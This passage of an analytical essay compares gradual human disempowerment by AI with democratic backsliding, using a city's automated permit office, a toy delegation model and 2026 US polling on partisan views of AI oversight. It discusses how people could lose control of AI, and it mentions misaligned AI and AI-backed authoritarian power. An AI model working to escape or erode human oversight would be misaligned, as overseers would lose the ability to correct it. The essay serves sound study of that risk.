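Many people start with a reason to object to AI, unlike partisans, who start with a reason to excuse their leader. Jedlička writes that many already feel threatened by AI, and he lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and strikes in the creative industries. He thinks resistance may grow because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organize than the workers earlier machines replaced. He also cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct impact of such resistance was often short-lived.

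Wariness of AI makes losing control less likely, at least at first, but it may fade with daily use. Jedlička himself expects some people to form bonds with AI systems that care for them or keep them company. He also imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose jobs and profits depend on AI and who defend its expansion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference", in which people accept decisions without scrutinizing them further. Someone can distrust AI in general and still accept, without checking, the decisions of a system that has handled her permits for five years, much as people despise Congress but re-elect their own representative.

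### No offender and no date

Istanbul's voters knew who had tried to overturn their election, and when, but the software's role in the building office grows through routine decisions by several managers over several years. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so a city could run short of experts before the software works well. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could lose their power in this way without anyone acting maliciously, and while keeping their right to vote.

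Backsliding can be hard to identify too, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that defenders of democracy often disagree about whether there is a threat. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform might allow later abuses. Citizens have to decide whether to keep the government in office without knowing what it intends, and even those who firmly oppose authoritarianism can end up enabling it. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model.

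Still, voters who discover that they have elected a would-be autocrat know whom to remove. If a city can't run its building office without software, residents may find that every manager had a sensible reason for relying on it and that a new mayor can't bring the inspectors back. They may also blame an expert who had no real control over the outcome, and firing that expert would leave the system as it was. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against such "moral crumple zones", in which experts without real control are there to absorb the liability.

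The lack of an offender makes people more likely to lose control of AI. This probably matters more than the lack of party loyalty, because even people who would judge an act fairly must first notice that someone has committed one.

### Choices that never reach a ballot

Hospitals decide how to sort patients, companies how to handle complaints, and individuals whether to ask an AI system for advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, stresses that deferring to AI is a problem only when it distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to judgments that are not really her own. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. A translator who would rather work without AI may therefore have to use it or lose clients to colleagues who do.

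A customer can drop one company's AI system without changing anything else in her life, whereas a voter has to take a candidate's plans for the courts along with his tax policy. But a small minority of customers has much less power than a small minority of voters. In Istanbul, about 7 percent of the AKP's March voters switched sides, which helped turn a near tie into a landslide. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 replaces its complaints staff with AI. If it loses 7 percent of its revenue but cuts its costs by a fifth, its profit rises from 10 to 21.

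Customers also need money to have influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and that about 60 percent of national output pays for labor. If AI took over most paid work, households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income, and companies would have less reason to care what households wanted. Moving choices out of elections therefore makes losing control more likely, especially where a service has no competitor.

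### A strongman still needs people

An elected strongman needs officials to carry out his orders if he defies a court, and soldiers and police to confront crowds that oppose him. Kulveit and colleagues add that he can't do too much harm to the population he recruits from. Automated forces would weaken these limits, although *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* describes rulers' falling dependence on their people as a more fundamental threat to democracy than deepfakes and disinformation.

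A strongman also needs taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI while they still have reason to spend the money on their citizens. It cites three oil states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, as a warning, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, but the country may be a better warning for that reason, since a government can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much say.

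For now, AI systems also need people to run the power stations, repair the data centers and guard both, and these workers could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can. This difference therefore has little effect on whether people lose control in the next few years, but it would make the loss far harder to reverse if machines replaced these workers.

The two problems could also merge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But it doubts that the people at the top of governments and AI companies would also lose power, unless the AI systems were misaligned (pursued aims their makers did not intend). It expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. One of them could be an authoritarian leader with robot soldiers who first won office with the votes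 of people who preferred his tax policy.

### When delegation is an improvement

Someone who accepts a decision by AI may not have given up anything she values. Graham and Svolik's respondents broadly agreed that the practices in the experiment were undemocratic, but people have no comparable agreement about whether software should approve a permit for a garage. If 60 percent of a city's residents are happy with AI permits, that doesn't show that they have traded away a principle.

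*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this argument furthest. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the dangers much more seriously, agrees that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

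That is a sensible standard for the building office. If the system makes fewer mistakes than officials did, and people can still overrule or withdraw it, residents get a better service and lose little. Counting automated decisions therefore exaggerates the danger. The case for going further depends on whose wishes the system follows, because a system that does what the housing department wants may not serve the tenants.

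The blog post also argues that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that people lose some of their ability to judge each time an institution bypasses them, which makes the next delegation look more reasonable.

### Ten steps of delegation

An example with invented numbers shows when small steps do more harm than good. A city can hand work to AI in ten steps, and each step brings a voter a benefit of 1. The first steps do her little harm, because officials can still check the results. Later steps do more, because fewer people remain who could check them. The total harm from k steps is 0.15k².

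| Steps taken | Total benefit | Total cost | Cost added by the last step | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.40 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.35 | 1.95 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.00 | 2.85 | −5.00 |

A voter who knows how much harm each step adds stops after three, because the fourth would add 1.05 in harm for a benefit of 1. If she instead assumes that every step does as much harm as the first, she accepts all ten. She expects a total harm of 1.5 for a benefit of 10, but the actual harm is 15.

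Moving gradually harms the voter here only because she misjudges the losses. A voter who judges them correctly is better off with gradual steps. If the city offered her all ten steps or none, she would refuse and miss the 1.65 she gains from the first three.

The example assumes that the voter's values stay the same, but they may change. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses the theory that people resist losing a right all at once but not bit by bit. He adds in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* that one step can make the next look moderate. Where handguns are legal, a total handgun ban may seem drastic. After a ban on small, cheap handguns, the total ban becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. A voter whose views shifted this way might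 accept the fourth step knowing exactly what she was giving up. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls the small-change slope "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one".

The example also has a single voter who gets all the benefits and suffers all the harms. When a faster permit helps an applicant but hurts her neighbors, the city can go too far even if everyone sees the harms, but it could do the same damage in one large step.

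### If nobody can undo a step

If steps are irreversible, the voter who sees the true costs still stops after three, so irreversibility doesn't hurt her. The outcome for a voter who misjudges the costs depends on when she learns the truth and whether she can go back. If she learns it after seven steps and can go back, she undoes four of them and is 1.65 ahead again. If she can't go back, she refuses the eighth step and stays 0.35 behind, or stays 5 behind if she learns the truth only after the tenth.

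Irreversibility also matters to someone who is right on average but unsure. Suppose the third step brings her a benefit of 1 and a loss of either 0.25 or 1.25, with equal chances. The average loss is still 0.75, so taking the step gains her 0.25 on average. But if she first watches another city try it, she can skip the step if the loss turns out to be 1.25. She then gains 0.75 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.375 on average, so waiting is better unless the delay loses her more than the 0.125 difference. If she could easily undo the step, she could find out how large the loss is by trying it.

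People can even give up the power to reverse a decision without misjudging anything. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask how a series of steps can end in catastrophe when the people harmed don't react in time. In the version of their model that Grillo and colleagues describe, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one. If they expect challengers to be worse, they keep a popular leader while he tilts elections in his favor, until they can hardly remove him. People could similarly give up the right to withdraw an AI system that is much better than the officials it replaced, because that right would seem to have little value while the system worked well.

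Refusing the next step may not help much either. Grillo and colleagues also describe a model in which a legislature can block a president's latest demand for power, but he keeps using the powers it already granted him. Similarly, if a city refuses the eighth step, the first seven are still in place.

Political changes are, at least sometimes, easier to reverse than the loss of human inspectors. Péter Magyar's party won enough seats to amend the constitution that Orbán's party had written. A parliament can restore a court's powers in weeks, but it can't bring back inspectors who retired ten years ago by passing a law. Jedlička notes that sunk costs and routines can make a technology hard to abandon, even if it isn't the best one. But he also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. A country that had kept its inspectors could train new ones for other countries, which would make the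 loss less permanent than it seems when only one city is considered.

Irreversibility is probably the most serious of these differences, because it prevents people from correcting a mistake.

### Signs that would show which differences matter

A city could switch off its permit system for one week a year and let officials decide. It would first ask residents and staff how long they expected the backlog to take to clear. If the backlog grew each year and their estimates did not, people would be misjudging the harm, like the voter who accepted all ten steps. If their estimates grew too and the city kept automating, they would be either accepting the harm or unable to stop it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that repeated studies of this kind might reveal a loss of control before the worst effects occur, though it is about military systems.

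Researchers could test how much a named offender matters by comparing cities where the council voted to let AI make decisions with cities where departments adopted it gradually. They would count how many cities in each group restored human review after similar failures. If the cities that voted restored it far more often, requiring a recorded vote before each handover of decisions to AI might protect people better than telling them more about AI. Cities that hold such votes may already care more about oversight, so the researchers would have to compare cities with similar oversight records.

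Testing whether wariness lasts would take a longer study that follows the same people from before a system arrives until several years afterwards. If their objections faded even where the system kept making mistakes, people would have lost the protection of wariness because they had grown used to the system. If objections faded only where mistakes became less common, people would have learned that the system worked.

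A state's dependence on its people is the hardest difference to test. Researchers could study whether governments that automate their police or fund themselves from AI profits respond less to public opinion than governments that automate only permits and paperwork. If they respond just as much, elections restrain governments more than Kulveit and colleagues think. But by the time a clear difference appeared, citizens of the less responsive states might have little power to change it.

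## Whether human oversight of AI could become a party issue

The politicians who decide whether an official must check the work of an AI system that issues permits belong to parties, even though the system does not. If Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides on that question, one party would defend human oversight and the other would oppose it, which would give the opposing party's supporters a reason to excuse weak oversight.

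### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people haven't worked out for themselves how much control officials should keep over software, and many adopt the position of a leader they trust. Political scientists call the leader's stated position an elite cue. An issue becomes partisan when the leaders of two parties send opposite cues and enough of their supporters hear them. Over time, the position also becomes a sign of party loyalty. A Republican who favors a rule associated with Democrats has to explain herself to her friends, so she may keep quiet or change her mind.

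The gap between the parties depends on how many people hear their leaders' positions as well as on how persuasive those positions are. Suppose 60 percent of each party's supporters want a law requiring an official to check every AI decision on welfare benefits. Republican leaders then oppose the law and Democratic leaders back it. If half of each party's supporters hear this, and a third of those who hear it and had disagreed with their leaders switch sides, support falls to 50 percent among Republicans and rises to about 67 percent among Democrats. If 90 percent hear it instead, support is 42 percent among Republicans and 72 percent among Democrats. The gap grows from about 17 points to 30, even though the leaders are no more persuasive.

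Climate change is the best-known American example of an issue that became partisan. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, proposed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. Eight House Republicans voted for a similar plan in 2009. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate program in the country's history. The votes are not strictly comparable, since the 2022 act also dealt with taxes and drug prices, but the parties' voters also grew further apart on climate over the same years. The unanimous vote in 1997 did not prevent this split, because senators had agreed only on what kinds of treaty to reject.

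### Agreement on the goal

In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults at the end of September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans, but 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

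Other polls from the same year show gaps of very different sizes. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) polled likely voters in Georgia. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives results from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll, and *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of likely voters.

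| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before their wide release | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| AI's growth carries a high risk that people will become unable to decide things without it | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 |
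| The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave it to companies (Georgia only) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose building data centers | Infobae | 75% | 47% | 28 |

Majorities of Republicans and Democrats agreed on everything except data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The gap between the parties is smallest on broad aims and widens when a question sets government against business, an old dispute between them, or concerns something companies are building now. Question wording and samples differ, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

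In an April 2025 academic poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that party made no significant difference once the analysis adjusted for ideology, age, race and other characteristics. Ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for one removes much of the other's effect, which helps to explain this result. Politicians could still use the unadjusted 12-point gap to make AI regulation a party issue.

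### Division over the price

AP-NORC's question on human control shares a weakness with direct questions about democracy: people give up nothing by saying yes. About half of the respondents also called promoting innovation highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. If eight in ten favored human control and five in ten favored innovation, at least three in ten favored both, and the poll can't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

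The parties differed on the priorities that human control might interfere with. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment. A rule that slows AI down therefore interferes more with what a typical Republican wants, even if she values human control as much as a Democrat does.

A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September asked whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind other countries. Respondents were split, though 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as Goddard reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks the answers down by 2024 vote. On the left, 58 percent wanted to pause AI development and 28 percent wanted it to continue. On the right, 44 percent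 wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue.

More of Trump's voters wanted a pause than did not, although he opposed one. But they were much more evenly divided than Harris's voters, and a small shift among them would put the two parties' majorities on opposite sides.

Mentioning China is not enough to produce this division. In a December 2025 survey of registered voters, eight in ten favored a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. That question presented care as a way to manage risks and, unlike the Politico question, left out the possibility that the country might lose its lead as a result. The two polls were nine months apart, so events may explain part of the difference. Still, politicians who oppose oversight have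 good reason to talk about losing to China, and those who support it have good reason to talk about safety.

The parties already disagree about AI rules that depend on other governments. In a May 2026 poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone (Fox News, 2026). An international agreement to slow AI down would address Republicans' worry about falling behind China, which would slow down too, but most Republicans distrust this kind of arrangement.

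### The parties have already swapped places

In 2023, about 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. By June 2025, the figures were 50 percent for Republicans and 51 percent for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In a March 2026 NBC News poll, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 33 percent of Republicans had positive views of AI and 33 percent had negative views, while 20 percent of Democrats had positive views and 56 percent had negative views.

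Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, and Republicans may have followed his lead. They may also worry less about any powerful technology while their own party is in charge. Littvay and colleagues found that Americans likewise worried less about a president closing Congress when he was from their own party. Neither explanation fits Democrats very well, because their concern rose most between 2021 and 2023, from 31 to 46 percent, under a Democratic president and as the first widely used chatbots arrived.

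Pew also found in March 2025 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican president had taken office two months earlier, so respondents were presumably thinking partly of who would do the regulating.

In Albania, the left governs and promoted Diella, while the right-wing opposition challenged it. The positions are reversed in the United States, where the right governs and promotes AI and most objections come from the left. Two countries are very little evidence, but they suggest that a party's position may depend more on whether it holds office than on its ideology. A government gains savings and prestige from automating decisions, while people unhappy with the results take their complaints to the opposition.

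### Neither party owns the issue

Polls disagree about which party voters trust on AI, mainly because they offer different options to people who don't want to choose one. NBC's poll let people answer that neither party was doing a good job or that both were about the same, and AP-NORC's offered similar options. In the Fox News poll (2026), nearly everyone named a party. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports the New York Times/Siena result.

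| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Did not pick one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |

None of these leads is large enough to rule out chance. The Siena result still attracted attention because AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. Democrats led on immigration and the economy.

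Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters a few days after Siena finished and reached a different conclusion. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes the party's advantage as "significant". Different samples and questions are more likely to explain the discrepancy than a sudden change of mind. Trump responded to public alarm about AI on 14 September, between the two polls, and his response may have reduced trust in his party. But AP-NORC found almost no difference between the parties later in the month, and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found only a small Democratic lead in early October.

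The share of people who trust neither party on AI matters more than either party's lead. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own would handle AI better, and about three in ten trusted neither. Party cues work partly because supporters assume their leaders know what they are doing, and many supporters don't yet assume that about AI.

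### What leaders have told their supporters

Trump's message has mostly been that AI needs few limits. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and rejected a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arguing that America should lead the race. In August 2026 he wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. Yet at the end of September he signed a voluntary accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to police themselves. A Republican could conclude either that AI needs no checks or that it needs some and the president has arranged them.

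Many Republicans had evidently not received a clear message on AI by mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of them approved of the president's performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were not sure about it. When asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first in AI, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation and 28 percent said safety. Only 3 percent of Democrats said safety. Since 73 percent of Republicans wanted safety to come first, some of them probably assumed that Trump agreed with them. Biased perception, one explanation for how voters treat undemocratic leaders, would predict this. Such misperception would also let Trump weaken oversight without losing supporters who want more of it.

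Both the left and the right have called for limits on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who is still influential among Trump's supporters, also wants limits. A Republican who distrusts technology companies can therefore find someone on her own side who agrees with her. Rothschild describes other Republicans' views as more nuanced than Trump's and says the Democrats lack a unified plan.

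The clearest vote in Congress on AI regulation was bipartisan. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI into Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have denied certain federal funds to any state that passed such a law. Seventeen Republican governors and other officials from both parties publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Senators probably agreed less than that result suggests. Republicans had written the moratorium into the bill, and once a provision is certain to lose, its supporters gain little by voting for it. A senator could also object to the federal government overriding the states without wanting any particular rule about AI. The vote, like the 1997 climate resolution, settled one narrow question.

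Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The averages show that members had not divided by party on safety as they had on data centers. Members may still have disagreed within each party, since a party split evenly between ones and fives has the same average as a party full of threes.

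### Data centers in the midterms

If human oversight of AI becomes partisan, it may happen through the dispute over data centers. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers before the November elections. Democrats who took a hard line on the issue won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), and their wins may encourage other Democrats to do the same.

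It is unclear how many votes the issue moved. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but people can call any number of things a major factor. When Siena asked in September for the single most important issue, fewer than 1 percent named AI or data centers. Newsweek points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters. That figure would mean more alongside the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, since nearly all Republicans lost ground and some boosters were bound to lose their seats.

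CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans told exit pollsters they opposed a new data center in their area, and that most of them voted Republican anyway. Graham and Svolik describe the same pattern in how voters respond to undemocratic acts.

Local ballot measures gave voters a way to object to data centers without leaving their party. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, one tally found 41 measures to restrict them in ten states, and voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers have different counts. The measures appeared mostly where opposition was presumably already strong, so the results are weak evidence about the country as a whole. But they suggest that voters can act on a shared worry more easily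 when the vote isn't tied to a candidate.

Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of support for human control of AI. Someone can oppose a data center because of her electricity bill and have no opinion on whether a machine should decide her benefit claim. Among opponents in the Siena poll, nearly a third gave climate change as their reason, while 18 percent mentioned a general distrust of AI. Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to cite the environment, and Republicans were more likely to cite distrust of AI. If Democrats campaign against data centers mainly on environmental grounds, they may push away the Republicans who are most worried about AI itself.

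### Whether a division would last

Human oversight of AI could become a party issue. Trump has taken a side, which gives voters a strong cue, and Democrats have just won elections campaigning on part of the opposite position. Oversight may also require slowing AI down, which involves issues the parties already disagree on: regulation, international agreements, the environment and competition with China. Scientists may not be able to keep the debate nonpartisan. A report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concludes that AI is not a polarized issue, but finds that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

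However, both parties are divided internally, and Republican governors want to keep their states' powers. Most Republican voters also favor more regulation than their president does. Opinion on AI has not settled either, since the party that worries more about it changed within three years. Views also differ by age. In the Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30, so a Republican who wants to win younger voters has a reason to depart from Trump's position.

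Both parties will probably keep saying that people should control AI while fighting over particular rules and who should enforce them. They may well switch sides in that fight when the presidency changes hands. The main threat to oversight would then come from the party in government, which would have the power to weaken it and whose supporters would be the least inclined to complain. A lasting split, like the one over climate change, would at least mean that one party always defended oversight, though oversight would lose its protection whenever that party lost an election.

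A separate vote in Congress on overriding state AI laws would be an early sign of whether human oversight of AI was becoming a party issue. If nearly all Republicans supported overriding them and nearly all Democrats opposed it, the parties' leaders would have split, regardless of how the Senate voted in 2025. Pollsters could then check whether voters were following their leaders. If they were, the gap between the parties' voters should be widest among people who pay close attention to politics, because they hear their leaders' positions first. If the gap were as wide among people who ignore politics, something else would have caused it, such as different experiences of AI at work.

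An experiment could measure how much party leaders' endorsements affect support for human oversight. Researchers would describe the same rule to everyone, for example that an official must be able to overrule any AI decision on benefits. They would tell a random third that Trump supports the rule, another third that Democratic leaders do, and the rest nothing about who supports it. Half the descriptions would also say that the rule adds three weeks to each claim. If Republicans' support depended mostly on who endorsed the rule, their present agreement with Democrats would be fragile. If it depended mostly on the delay, politicians would find it hard to make the rule a party issue, but people in both parties might give it up for a faster payment.

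The strongest test will come when a Democrat next becomes president. If Republicans are then the more worried party again, as they were in 2023, Americans' views on who should control AI will have depended largely on who was in power.
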